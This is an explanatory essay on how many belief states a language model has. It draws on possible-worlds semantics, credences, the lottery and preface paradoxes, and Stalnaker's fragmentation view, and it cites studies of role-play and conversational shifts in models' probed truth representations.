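# How Many Belief States a Language Model Has, and What Tells Them Apart

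## What a belief state is and what it means to count them

A belief state is everything an agent takes to be true at one time, insofar as it guides the agent's actions. Philosophers disagree about whether a person has one belief state or several. The same question now arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers have begun to extract something like beliefs from them, and the results are sometimes inconsistent.

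A language model will normally say that the Earth orbits the Sun, but it will assert the opposite if a user asks it to play Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) start with this example in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a similar reversal in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions about chakras, the energy centres of Indian spiritual tradition. With no text before the questions, the model got 77.8% right. When the researchers first inserted a ready-made conversation in which a chatbot praises the power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god, the score fell to 0%. Guessing would have got about half right, so the model was not simply confused about the subject. Its score on general factual questions fell only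 from 99% to 95%.

Such a model might be a single undecided believer, two believers, or no believer at all. To choose between these descriptions, we need to define what a belief state contains and when two belief states differ.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), believing something means taking it to be true. This requires no reflection. Most people believe that they have heads but seldom think about it. People believe propositions, which are what sentences express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share the belief.

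A possible world is a way things could be, complete in every respect that matters to the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* uses the example of someone who wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna. The worlds in this case differ in who wins and can leave out whether the winner is left-handed. On this approach, a proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second. Several propositions are consistent when at least one world belongs to all of them.

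The standard representation of a belief state is also a set of worlds, B, which contains the worlds that the agent's beliefs leave open. In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal credit this representation to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962. The agent believes p when B is a subset of the p-worlds, disbelieves p when B contains no p-world, and otherwise has no opinion on p.

Take three propositions:

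- p: the Earth orbits the Sun.
- q: nearby stars shift slightly in the sky over the year.
- r: there is life on Mars.

Each can be true or false, which gives eight worlds.

| World | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true |
| w2 | true | true | false |
| w3 | true | false | true |
| w4 | true | false | false |
| w5 | false | true | true |
| w6 | false | true | false |
| w7 | false | false | true |
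| w8 | false | false | false |

If an agent believes p, B contains none of w5 to w8. Suppose she also believes that if p, then q. That conditional is false only at w3 and w4, where p is true and q is false, so B contains neither. Only w1 and w2 remain, and q is true at both, so she believes q whether or not she ever drew the inference. If B contains both w1 and w2, she has no opinion about life on Mars.

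This result holds in general. If B lies inside each of several propositions, it lies inside their intersection, and if that intersection lies inside some further proposition, so does B. An agent who believes several propositions therefore also believes whatever follows from them together, which philosophers call closure. Her beliefs are also consistent as long as B is non-empty, because any world in B makes all of them true. To believe both p and not-p, she would need a B inside both {w1, w2, w3, w4} and {w5, w6, w7, w8}, and only the empty set is inside both. B has to be non-empty because the empty set is a subset of every proposition, so an agent with an empty B would believe everything.

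An agent described in this way therefore believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which real agents do not. Kipper and colleagues imagine a man called Chip who knows by heart that the security code on his debit card is 107. The number 107 is prime in every possible world, so every world where the code is 107 is also a world where the code is prime. If a single set of worlds represents Chip's beliefs, then he believes that his code is prime even if he has never thought about it.

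Real people can have inconsistent beliefs too. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he had once believed that the train tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis allowed 20 degrees of slack for "roughly", but the first two beliefs still imply an angle of at least 50 degrees between the street and the tracks. No world makes all three beliefs true, so no non-empty B fits him.

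In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan represents Lewis's beliefs with two sets of worlds instead of one. Street and tracks both run north–south in the worlds of one set, and both run east–west in the worlds of the other. Each set is consistent and closed. The belief that street and tracks are parallel belongs to both sets, but each belief about compass directions belongs to only one. In images Egan borrows, a single set is a map the person steers by, and a collection of sets is an atlas from which the person picks a map to suit the occasion. Following Seth Yalcin, he uses "belief state" for a single map and "doxastic state" for the atlas. That usage fits the definition above with one refinement. Each belief state holds everything the agent takes to be true for the purposes of some part of what it does, or for any purpose if the agent has only one belief state.

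### Degrees of belief

People are surer of some things than of others. A credence function can represent this, while a plain set of worlds cannot. It assigns each proposition a number between 0 and 1, the agent's degree of belief in it, and it obeys the axioms of probability: no number is negative, the set of all worlds gets 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two credences when A and B cannot both be true. With eight worlds, a credence function consists of eight weights that add up to 1, one for each world, and the credence in a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

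If the agent puts a total weight of 0.8 on w1 and w2, 0.1 on w3 and w4, and 0.1 on w7 and w8, she has credence 0.9 in p, 0.9 in "if p, then q", and 0.8 in q. A weaker form of closure still holds. She can be less sure of the conclusion than of either premise, but with credence 0.9 in each premise, her credence in q cannot be below 0.8. Her credences in p and not-p must also add up to 1, which is the probabilistic counterpart of consistency.

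One traditional way to measure a credence is to find the highest price the agent would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who dislikes risk may refuse a bet priced at exactly her credence. Odd betting is therefore weak evidence of a second credence function, and the same caution applies to inferring beliefs from any other behaviour.

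Time also complicates the count, because someone who bets heavily on p on Monday and heavily against it on Friday may have learned something in between. Under the usual rule for learning, conditionalization, an agent who becomes certain of A and nothing stronger adopts her old credences conditional on A, so her new credence in B is Pr(A and B) divided by Pr(A). An agent whose credence function changes by this rule still has a single belief state at each time. Egan therefore draws his examples mostly from what a person does, or is disposed to do, at one time. He adds that later behaviour can also count against a single state when no plausible series of updates leads to it from the earlier behaviour. The Aristotle case seems to be such a case, since a request to play a part gives no evidence about the solar system.

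### Believers, states and representations

The question "how many?" can have three different objects, and an answer about one settles little about the others.

The most obvious thing to count is believers. The number of human believers is rarely in doubt, because for practical purposes we can count bodies. Two people who agree about everything are still two believers, although the same set B describes them both.

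Counting belief states means counting how many one believer has. On Egan's account, Lewis has at least two.

Internal representations are the items that carry a belief state, perhaps sentences in the head or patterns of activity in a network. Their number can be very different from the number of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11, and so on without end. Nobody stores all of these separately. For the eight-world agent, there are 256 propositions. With B = {w1, w2}, she believes 64 of them, disbelieves 64 and has no opinion on the other 128. She has 64 beliefs and one belief state, but we can't infer from either number how her brain stores information. It might use something like a map, on which moving a mountain north changes its distance from every other place at once,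 or something like a list of sentences, each of which has to be corrected separately.

A belief state may not even correspond to a stored item. A chess program can bring its queen out early in almost every game although no line of its code specifies this, because the habit emerges from its other rules. So counting the internal markers of truth in a network is not enough to establish how many belief states it has. That also requires an argument about how the network uses what it stores.

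The Aristotle case shows how easy it is to confuse the counts, because the same two answers on the screen fit three possibilities. There may be two believers, a modern assistant and an ancient philosopher, with one belief state each. There may be one believer with two states. Or there may be one believer who has one state and speaks Aristotle's lines as an actor would.

### How a language model produces an answer

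A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the text available to it at any moment, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier output. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the steps in *Where is the Mind?*. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Some parts of each layer bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and others work on the current position alone. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the network again, so a paragraph takes hundreds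 of passes through the same weights.

The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the same weights to give the plain answer about the Earth and the answer in character. Only the context differs, which changes the activations. The weights dispose the model to both answers all along, and an operator can run both conversations at the same time, so "the model changed its mind" does not describe the case well.

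Researchers can also study a model's activations rather than its words by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as truth. Sturgeon and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of 800 true and 800 false statements. They then fitted a weighted sum of those activations that tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. Its coefficients define a truth direction in the space of activations. To compare models, the researchers rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They could then test whether role play changes the score of a statement, such as a long-refuted theory that Darwin would have accepted.

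When Sturgeon and colleagues instructed models to play a historical figure, the models' answers changed but their probe scores stayed nearly the same. In the chakra conversation of Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, the internal reading reversed along with the answers. Examining a model's internals therefore does not resolve the puzzle. It is also uncertain whether probes measure belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and they use "belief" only as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure.

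Two more candidates for the believer are the virtual instance and the persona. A virtual instance is a model running on one conversation, regardless of the hardware used. Successive messages in that conversation may go to different data centres, and a single chip can serve many users at once. A persona is a stable, recurring profile of traits, values and apparent beliefs, such as the helpful assistant that most commercial chatbots present. Beckmann and Butlin note that many characters a model can play may be too fleeting to count as personas. An Aristotle played for one evening could be one of these. It is disputed whether the believer is the model, the instance or the persona, or whether there is a believer at all.

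### The other sense of "belief state"

The term has an older technical use in machine learning. An observer who cannot see a system's state directly can keep a probability distribution over the states it might be in and update it with each observation. Engineers call this distribution a belief state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes an experiment in which a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned to predict sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. For every input, probability theory determines the best distribution over those three states, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Together the points form a fractal, and a two-dimensional slice of the network's activations closely resembled it.

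This is good evidence that a network can keep track of whatever generates its input, but it isn't direct evidence of what the network believes about planets or chakras. A model could accurately track that Aristotle is the speaker, and write his lines accordingly, without having any belief state in which the Earth stands still. This report uses "belief state" in the philosophers' sense, the agent's picture of the world as it guides action, rather than the engineers' sense.

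### One, several or none

On the one-state answer, a single set of worlds or a single credence function explains everything an agent does out of belief. Apparent conflicts come from pretence, slips, changes of mind or faulty measurement. A language model would then have one body of information about the world, and its roles would be performances that draw on it.

On the second answer, an agent has a bounded number of belief states, each internally coherent and each used for some range of questions or tasks. Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire by their joint role in explaining action, is one of the main sources of this view. Without the bound, an observer could posit a new state for every new piece of behaviour, and the account would fit any behaviour without explaining it.

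The third answer is that there are no belief states to count. Eliminativists hold this view about people, and expect science to drop belief as it dropped phlogiston. One can deny that language models have beliefs without denying that people do, on the ground that a system which only continues text in a suitable voice takes nothing to be true. Interpretationists think a system has the beliefs whose attribution predicts its behaviour well enough. They are not committed to any of the three answers in advance, because they think the number depends on which attribution predicts best.

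## Whether one state can hold everything a person justifiably believes

Simon Evnine argues for a single belief state on the grounds that people need to combine their beliefs when they decide how to act. Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, quotes him as saying that belief provides a "single, integrated informational system", which an agent needs because a complicated world calls for everything she knows that might be relevant. For example, a woman deciding whether to cycle to work may need to combine the weather forecast, the state of her brakes and the fact that a colleague has borrowed her lock. She learned these things at different times and for different purposes, and any of them could settle the decision. If she kept the forecast in one belief state and the brakes in another, she would sometimes make a worse choice than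 her information allowed.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Evnine also argues in his 2008 book *Epistemic Dimensions of Personhood* that every agent has to put pieces of information together, and that whatever combines them must obey the rules for "and", which allow inferring "p and q" from p and q, and either one from "p and q". He adds that believing a conjunction normally just is believing its parts, in which case closure under conjunction would follow automatically.

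The reviewer doubts both steps. A fly combines visual information when it lands, presumably without a concept of conjunction. And Nick may believe that there is a spare coat in the hall and that Nora needs a coat, but not offer her the coat. The obvious explanation is that he hasn't combined the two beliefs. Evnine's only exception to closure is for people who sometimes partition their minds to avoid a conflict between different sides of their lives. His example, from Peter Geach, is a Japanese astronomer who treats the sun sometimes as a god and sometimes as a body to investigate. Nick is just inattentive and has no such conflict to avoid.

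Lengbeyer objects to Evnine's assumption that a belief is relevant whenever it bears on the topic. He thinks it also has to suit the task. On his view, people store ideas in clusters tied to familiar activities, and a simplified idea can be more useful in its own activity than the accurate version. For example, a navigator who plots her position by the stars can treat them as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, since the accurate picture would only slow her down.

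Both arguments concern what is useful to an agent, so neither shows how human minds work. Evnine's argument still supports the standard that an agent should combine two pieces of information when they bear on the same choice, because she does worse by her own judgment if she doesn't. Decision theorists have made this standard precise.

### A betting argument for a single credence function

Coherence arguments start from an agent's choices and try to show that she will do needlessly badly unless those choices fit one credence function. The best known is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It uses the $1 tickets from the previous section:

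1. An agent's credence in a proposition is the price at which she would either buy or sell the ticket on it.
2. Suppose her credence is 0.4 that the Reds will win an election, 0.3 that the Greens will, and 0.8 that one or the other will. Only one party can win, so the probability axioms require the last number to be 0.7.
3. A bookmaker sells her the "Reds or Greens" ticket for 80 cents and buys the two single-party tickets from her for 40 and 30 cents. She considers each trade fair, and she is now 10 cents down.
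4. If either party wins, she collects $1 on the ticket she bought and pays out $1 on one she sold. If neither wins, nobody pays anything. She loses 10 cents in every case.
5. If her credence in "Reds or Greens" had been below 0.7, the bookmaker could have made a certain profit by reversing all three trades. At exactly 0.7 he could not.
6. Other violations of the axioms expose her to a sure loss in the same way, and prices that obey the axioms never do.
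7. A rational agent does not have prices that guarantee her a loss, so her credences form a credence function.

A variant of the argument applies to someone with two credence functions. Suppose a man has credence 0.9 in some proposition at the office and 0.3 at home, and learns nothing on the way. The bookmaker sells him a ticket at the office for 90 cents and buys it back at home for 30. He loses 60 cents whether or not the proposition is true. This happens even if each of his credence functions obeys the axioms, because the loss comes from having two.

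One can object to step 3, because an agent who would accept each trade on its own might refuse the third once she has noticed the other two. One can also object to step 7, because most people never meet such a bookmaker. Defenders reply that the bookmaker only exposes a fault that is already there. The agent values the "Reds or Greens" ticket at 80 cents and the two single-party tickets at 70 cents together, though the two pay exactly what the one does. This reply works less well against the man with two credence functions, who may never compare his office price with his home price, and Lengbeyer could say that he doesn't need to.

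The argument is also about rational agents. It gives a reason to have one credence function, and real people may fall short of that. (Some theorists weaken the conclusion and represent an uncertain agent by a family of credence functions.)

### The lottery paradox

The single state in the one-state view could now be either a closed set of beliefs or a credence function. The simplest way to connect the two is the Lockean thesis, according to which an agent believes a proposition when her credence in it reaches some threshold below 1, such as 0.99. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* lists two well-known drawbacks: beliefs that meet the threshold are not closed under conjunction, and they can be inconsistent. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox illustrates both problems.

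An agent knows that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, which is above the threshold, so she believes that it will lose. She believes the same of every other ticket. If her beliefs are closed, she also believes that all the tickets will lose, although she knows that one will win.

The lottery has 1,000 possible worlds, one for each possible winner. When the agent comes to believe that ticket 1 will lose, world 1 drops out of B, the set of worlds from the previous section. Once she believes the same about each ticket, B is empty.

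Her credence function does not have this problem. It assigns 0.001 to each world, so her credence that the first k tickets will all lose is 1 − k/1,000, which is exactly 0.99 for ten tickets and 0.989 for eleven. She can therefore believe that the first ten will all lose, but not that the first eleven will.

Four assumptions clash:

- Rational credences obey the probability axioms.
- A person justifiably believes whatever reaches the threshold.
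- Justified beliefs are closed under conjunction.
- Nobody justifiably believes a contradiction.

Very few philosophers give up the last one. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold of 0.9999 leads to the same result with 10,000 tickets. A threshold of 1 would avoid the paradox, but then people would believe only what they would bet on at any odds, which excludes most of what we ordinarily say they believe.

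Someone might still argue that the agent believes only that her ticket is very likely to lose, because she knows nothing about it except the odds. The preface paradox doesn't depend on beliefs based only on odds.

### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who has good grounds for every statement in a book but has found errors in every similar book they wrote before. The author seems justified in believing each statement, and also in writing in the preface that at least one is false.

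If the claims are independent and the author has credence 0.99 in each, the credence that they are all true is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of claims.

| Number of claims | Credence that all are true | Credence that at least one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.096 |
| 70 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| 459 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

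With 100 claims, the author's credence that there is an error in the book is 0.63. This is below the threshold, so the author doesn't believe there is one, and the 100 beliefs are consistent. But closure requires the author to believe that the whole book is true, though their credence in that is only 0.37. It seems irrational to believe something one thinks is more likely false than true. With 459 claims, the credence that there is an error also reaches the threshold, so the author has the inconsistent beliefs that Makinson described.

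Evnine defends closure by pointing out that without the belief in the conjunction, the author would still believe every statement in the book and also believe that one of them is false. He concludes that some other defect must be to blame. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that closure could still make a bad situation worse, and that the author's position looks natural and tolerable until one applies closure to it. The case with 100 claims supports this reply, because the author's beliefs in that case are consistent before closure is applied. Anyone who believes many things and knows that she is fallible is in much the same position as the author.

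### Ways out, and how many states each leaves

Kyburg, Richard Foley and David Christensen respond by giving up or restricting closure. Makinson's *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule. The loss is limited, because the doubt about a conjunction is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. It reached that sum for the two premises at 0.9 in the previous section, and it does so again in the lottery, where each ticket adds 0.001. In the preface case the loss is smaller.

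This also answers the objection that people couldn't reason without closure. If an argument has ten premises, each with a credence of 0.999, its conclusion has a credence of at least 0.99, which is good enough for most purposes. *Reasoning without the conjunction closure* develops a similar idea, in which a reasoner uses confidence levels to judge when it is safe to combine beliefs.

On this response, the agent has a single credence function, and her outright beliefs are just the propositions that reach the threshold. No set of worlds could give her exactly those beliefs, so they don't form a belief state in that sense. They may not guide her actions either. *Knowledge* gives the example of Ragnar, who should take the bus even though it probably won't rain and walking is better when it is dry. Suppose that walking is 2 points better than the bus in dry weather and 20 points worse in rain,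 and that the chance of rain is 10%. Walking is then worse by 0.2 points on average (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20), so someone who simply acted on the belief that it won't rain would make the wrong choice.

MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief: What is it Good for?*, suggests that outright belief serves to track what an agent would accept as a reason, while credences explain her behaviour. If he is right, the credence function is the better candidate for a belief state as this report defines it, because it is what guides action.

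Hannes Leitgeb keeps closure and lets the threshold vary. As Staffel explains, his stability theory is meant to reconcile three assumptions: rational beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction, rational credences satisfy the probability axioms, and a rational agent believes any proposition in which her credence reaches some threshold. Leitgeb calls a proposition stable if the agent's credence in it would stay above one half after she learned any proposition compatible with it. In the 2013 version, she believes the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it, and the threshold is her credence in that strongest proposition.

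When there are finitely many worlds, a set that leaves out some of the agent's credence is stable if every world in it has more weight than all the worlds outside it together. Suppose the agent from the previous section, who had a credence of 0.8 in {w1, w2}, divides it equally between the two worlds. Each has a weight of 0.4, and everything outside has 0.2, so {w1, w2} is stable, but neither world forms a stable set alone. She therefore believes that the Earth orbits the Sun and that nearby stars shift in the sky, and her threshold is 0.8.

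In the lottery, no set that leaves out a world is stable, because any world left out has the same weight, 0.001, as each world in the set. The threshold therefore rises to 1, and the agent doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose. But if she considers only whether ticket 1 will win, there are just two possibilities, winning with a weight of 0.001 and losing with a weight of 0.999. The second is stable, so she believes that ticket 1 will lose. A drawback of the theory is that what she believes depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Clarke also lets belief depend on context in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, to show that Makinson's author has no inconsistent beliefs after all.

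Depending on the question, the agent believes outright either that ticket 1 will lose or that it might win. Her information stays the same, and her credence that the ticket will lose is 0.999 throughout, so this kind of variation in outright belief is not evidence of a second belief state.

A third response distinguishes believing something from accepting it for a purpose. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not another. What an agent accepts can leave out some of her beliefs and include things she doesn't believe, and Bratman denies that this is mere pretence. Lengbeyer's simplified ideas may often work like this. The navigator accepts that the stars turn around the Earth while she plots her course, but she need not ever believe it. Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency,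 Understanding, and Acceptance*, applies the requirement of consistency and closure to acceptance instead of belief. The book's author can then accept all of it while writing it and still doubt that all of it is true.

In *The Problem of Deduction*, a chapter reprinted from his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Stalnaker (2012) uses "acceptance" more broadly than Bratman does, to cover presupposing, presuming, postulating, positing, assuming and supposing as well as believing. He offers it as a technical term for a natural class of attitudes, not as an analysis of the everyday word. Belief is one kind of acceptance for Stalnaker, whereas Bratman contrasts the two. On either usage, a person can accept different and even incompatible things for different purposes without having several belief states. To attribute a second belief state to her, we would need to show that she believes what she accepts.

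The last option is to keep closure but spread the beliefs over several states, as Egan does with Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. This naturally describes people like Nick, who fail to combine what they know, but it fits the two paradoxes badly. If everything the ticket holder believes in a state must have a probability of at least 0.99, no state can rule out more than ten tickets, so she would need at least 100 states to cover all 1,000. The book's author would also need 100 states, one for each claim, because any two claims together have a probability of only 0.98. The author could instead have just two states, one for writing the chapters and one for writing the preface, but in the first the author would believe that the whole book is true.

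The extra states also aren't needed to explain either case. The ticket holder will sell a ticket for the same price whatever she is doing, and the author has every claim in mind when writing the preface. They don't believe the conjunction because they understand how quickly small doubts add up, not because they have failed to connect their beliefs.

The paradoxes therefore refute one version of the one-state view. If a high credence short of certainty is always enough for justified belief, no consistent and closed set contains everything a person justifiably believes. A single credence function, however, handles both cases.

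This matters for counting belief states because inconsistent beliefs are weaker evidence of a second state when it takes more of them to produce the inconsistency, and sometimes they are no evidence at all. If n propositions cannot all be true, then at most n − 1 of them are true in any world, so the credences that one function assigns to them can add up to at most n − 1. The ticket holder has 1,000 credences of 0.999 and is certain that some ticket will win. These 1,001 credences add up to exactly 1,000, the most that a single function allows. If Lewis had held each of his three beliefs about Princeton with credence 0.99, the total would have been 2.97. The limit for three propositions is 2, so no single credence function could have described him. The same test applies to a language model if researchers can measure its degrees of belief as well as its yes/no answers.

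## Stalnaker's pragmatic account and the case for several states

One credence function can describe both the ticket holder in the lottery paradox and the author in the preface paradox, so neither paradox requires a second belief state. Robert Stalnaker's case for several states starts from his account of belief in *Inquiry* (1984).

### Belief as a disposition to act

Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, in two definitions that Stanley quotes in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. A person who desires something is disposed to do what would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. A person who believes p is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true. For example, a man who wants a beer and walks to the fridge does something that would get him a beer if there were one in the fridge. If the fridge is empty, the walk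 is still evidence of what he believed. The definitions don't require sentences in the head, and Stalnaker explains the unreflective behaviour of dogs and children in the same way.

But behaviour alone doesn't settle what someone believes. A woman who opens an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off. Or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas pour rain on whoever holds them. An observer can always make an odd belief fit someone's behaviour by attributing an equally odd desire to them.

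Stalnaker therefore adds a condition about where beliefs come from. We believe p when we are in a state that, under optimal conditions, we would be in only if p were true. Under those conditions, we would also be in the state because of p or something that entails p. He calls this relation indication. The rings of a tree indicate its age, because in normal conditions a tree has forty rings only if it is forty years old. Beliefs can be false because conditions are not always optimal. A woman who hears a dripping gutter may wrongly believe that it is raining, but her state still counts as that belief because rain normally causes it.

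On Stalnaker's account, the causes of a belief settle its content, and its link to action through desire makes it a belief. A tree has no beliefs, since its rings don't combine with desires to produce action. Stanley describes the aim as explaining belief without already relying on notions like meaning or belief. For this to work, we must be able to say what the optimal conditions are without mentioning the agent's other beliefs, so "when nothing has misled her" would not be good enough.

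### Why every believer seems to know all of mathematics

According to Stalnaker, both parts of this account make the content of a belief a set of possible worlds. An example from Yablo's *Attitudes, the Pragmatic Theory* (2011) shows why indication does this. Someone can apparently believe that the Pope will arrive in a couple of weeks without believing that he will arrive in a fortnight. But the two conditions hold in exactly the same worlds, so no state of a person could vary with one and not the other.

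The link between belief and action also leads Stalnaker to conclude that two agents can have the same beliefs in radically different forms. To choose well, an agent has to distinguish different ways things might be, but how she represents them makes no difference. A traveller with a map and a traveller with a memorised list of turnings can take the same route for the same reasons.

Stanley notes that the argument from indication seems to presuppose that facts are no finer than sets of worlds. An opponent could object that two different facts can hold in all the same worlds.

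Closure follows from the definition of indication. Suppose someone believes p, and p entails q. Under optimal conditions she is in her belief state only if p is true, and so only if q is true. She is in that state because of p or something that entails p, and anything that entails p also entails q. She therefore meets the definition of believing q.

Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, draws two consequences from closure. Anyone who believes anything believes all necessary truths, because every proposition entails them. Nobody believes a necessary falsehood, because it entails every proposition and nobody believes every proposition. A dog that believes its bowl is full would therefore believe every theorem of arithmetic, and no pupil would ever have held a false belief about a sum. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

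Stalnaker agrees that these results look wrong. If he had adopted sets of worlds only to systematise our intuitions about belief, he says, he should replace them with something finer. But he also has an argument for using sets of worlds, so he tries to explain the counterexamples another way. Finer contents also have drawbacks. Some philosophers add impossible worlds, in which contradictions can be true, but Bjerring and Schwarz argue in *Granularity problems* that this gives up most of what made possible worlds attractive.

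Stalnaker's solution is to keep the sets of worlds and drop the assumption that an agent has only one.

### Two states at once

The argument from indication starts from a single belief. It extends to what follows from two beliefs together only if both belong to the same belief state, which the pragmatic account doesn't guarantee. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) quotes the key passage from chapter 5 of Stalnaker's *Inquiry*. Stalnaker writes that one belief state may explain how a person is disposed to behave in one kind of context, or with respect to one kind of action, while a different belief state explains her dispositions elsewhere. She need not be switching or wavering between them: "the agent might, at the same time, be in two stable belief states". This is possible because a disposition exists even when nothing triggers it,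 just as a sugar cube sitting in a bowl can be both soluble and brittle.

Here is a minimal case, adapted from their example of a football match cancelled because of rain. Marta hears rain, takes her umbrella and sets off for the stadium to see a match. If a friend asked her what happens when it rains, she would say that the club cancels the match. Let p be "it is raining" and q be "the match is cancelled".

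| World | p | q | In state 1 | In state 2 | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | true | false | yes | no | no |
| w3 | false | true | no | yes | no |
| w4 | false | false | no | yes | no |

In State 1, which explains the umbrella and the journey, she believes that it is raining and has no opinion on whether the match is off. In State 2, which explains the answer she would give her friend, she believes that if it rains, the match is off, and has no opinion on the weather. She believes q in neither state, because each contains a world where q is false. Each state is closed, but the list of everything she believes in one state or the other is not, because it includes p and "if p, then q" but leaves out q.

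On this account, deduction means merging the two states. Marta keeps only the worlds in both, which leaves w1, so she now believes the match is off and goes home. She has learned nothing about the weather or the club, but she acts differently. This explains why deduction is useful. An agent with a single closed state would already be acting on every consequence of her beliefs and would gain nothing by working them out.

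Merging is harder when the states have no world in common, as with Lewis's two maps of Princeton. He couldn't keep everything in both, so he gave up one compass direction from each. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes his later account, in which he says he came to believe that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

According to the course handout *Conditional belief* (2025), Stalnaker describes a belief state by a set of worlds and a change function, which specifies how the agent is disposed to revise her beliefs when she gets new information. The change function helps distinguish a second state from a readiness to change one's mind. Before Marta heard the rain, she was disposed to believe it was raining as soon as she heard it, and that disposition belonged to a single state. But we need two states to explain her journey and her answer to her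 friend, even though she receives no new evidence about the weather or the club in between.

### What makes two states two

Stalnaker's account implies that an agent has two belief states when explaining some of her behaviour requires one state and explaining other behaviour requires another. How her brain stores the information doesn't settle how many she has.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses a simple machine of Stalnaker's that illustrates the difference. The machine takes two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Given 1571 and 1591, both components register "odd", which implies that the sum is even. But the machine can't make its output depend on whether the sum is even until someone adds a component C that combines the two results. When C controls the output, the machine responds one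 way to two odd or two even numbers and another way to a mixed pair.

Component A still registers whether the first number is odd, but the machine as a whole can no longer act on that information, because it treats two odd numbers like two even ones. The machine's parts carry different information, but *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* concludes that the machine isn't in a fragmented belief state, because a belief state has to guide behaviour in at least some possible situation.

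Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, makes the same point about brains and sets out the conditions the behaviour must meet. In some contexts, the best explanation of what a person does must be that she takes p to be true, and in others that she doesn't. The difference must not be due to a change of belief.

These conditions are demanding, because an explanation with one state is usually better than an explanation with two. If a man says he is a vegetarian while eating a steak, we should first suspect that he uses the word in an unusual way. Schwarz considers a second state a last resort, but he thinks one may be justified for a split-brain patient, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Such a patient may point correctly at an object while sincerely saying that he has no idea where it is.

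Stalnaker thinks that ascriptions of belief describe something in the agent. According to Schwarz, in *Stalnaker against internalism*, he takes them to characterise the agent's behavioural dispositions, functional architecture and causal relations to the environment. None of these depends on whether anyone is trying to explain them. So even if the number of states depends on the best explanation, it need not depend on what an observer wants explained.

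An observer who cares only about Marta's clothes can explain them with state 1, but Marta would still give the same answer about cancelled matches if asked. We need at least two states to explain all her dispositions, because a single state that explained both the umbrella and the answer would contain only w1, and then she wouldn't set off to see the match. The smallest number of states that explains all of an agent's dispositions is therefore a fact about the agent, even if an observer with a narrower interest ignores some of those dispositions.

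This minimum is only as precise as the standard for a good explanation. Since the pragmatic account defines belief and desire together, an observer can often explain the same action with a different belief by also changing the desire. Perhaps Marta believes that the match is off and goes because she likes empty stadiums. Her surprise at a locked gate would count against this, but other cases will be harder to settle. Observers can also disagree about whether an odd action is a slip, and about how much behaviour an extra state must explain to be worth adding. The number of mountains in a range is uncertain in a similar way, because it depends on how deep a dip must be to separate two peaks, even though the rock itself doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

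### Ignorance of mathematics

Splitting an agent's beliefs into several states can explain why Marta missed something that might have been false, but it cannot by itself explain ignorance of necessary truths. Fermat's last theorem is the claim that no positive whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two others raised to the same power. It is true in every possible world, so Marta believes it in state 1, in state 2, in the merged state and in any state we get by dividing her beliefs further.

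Stalnaker replies that Marta lacks information about a sentence. The words that express the theorem could have meant something else, so it is a contingent fact that they express a truth, and she can fail to believe this fact. On this metalinguistic view, we learn something about the sentences we use when we prove a theorem.

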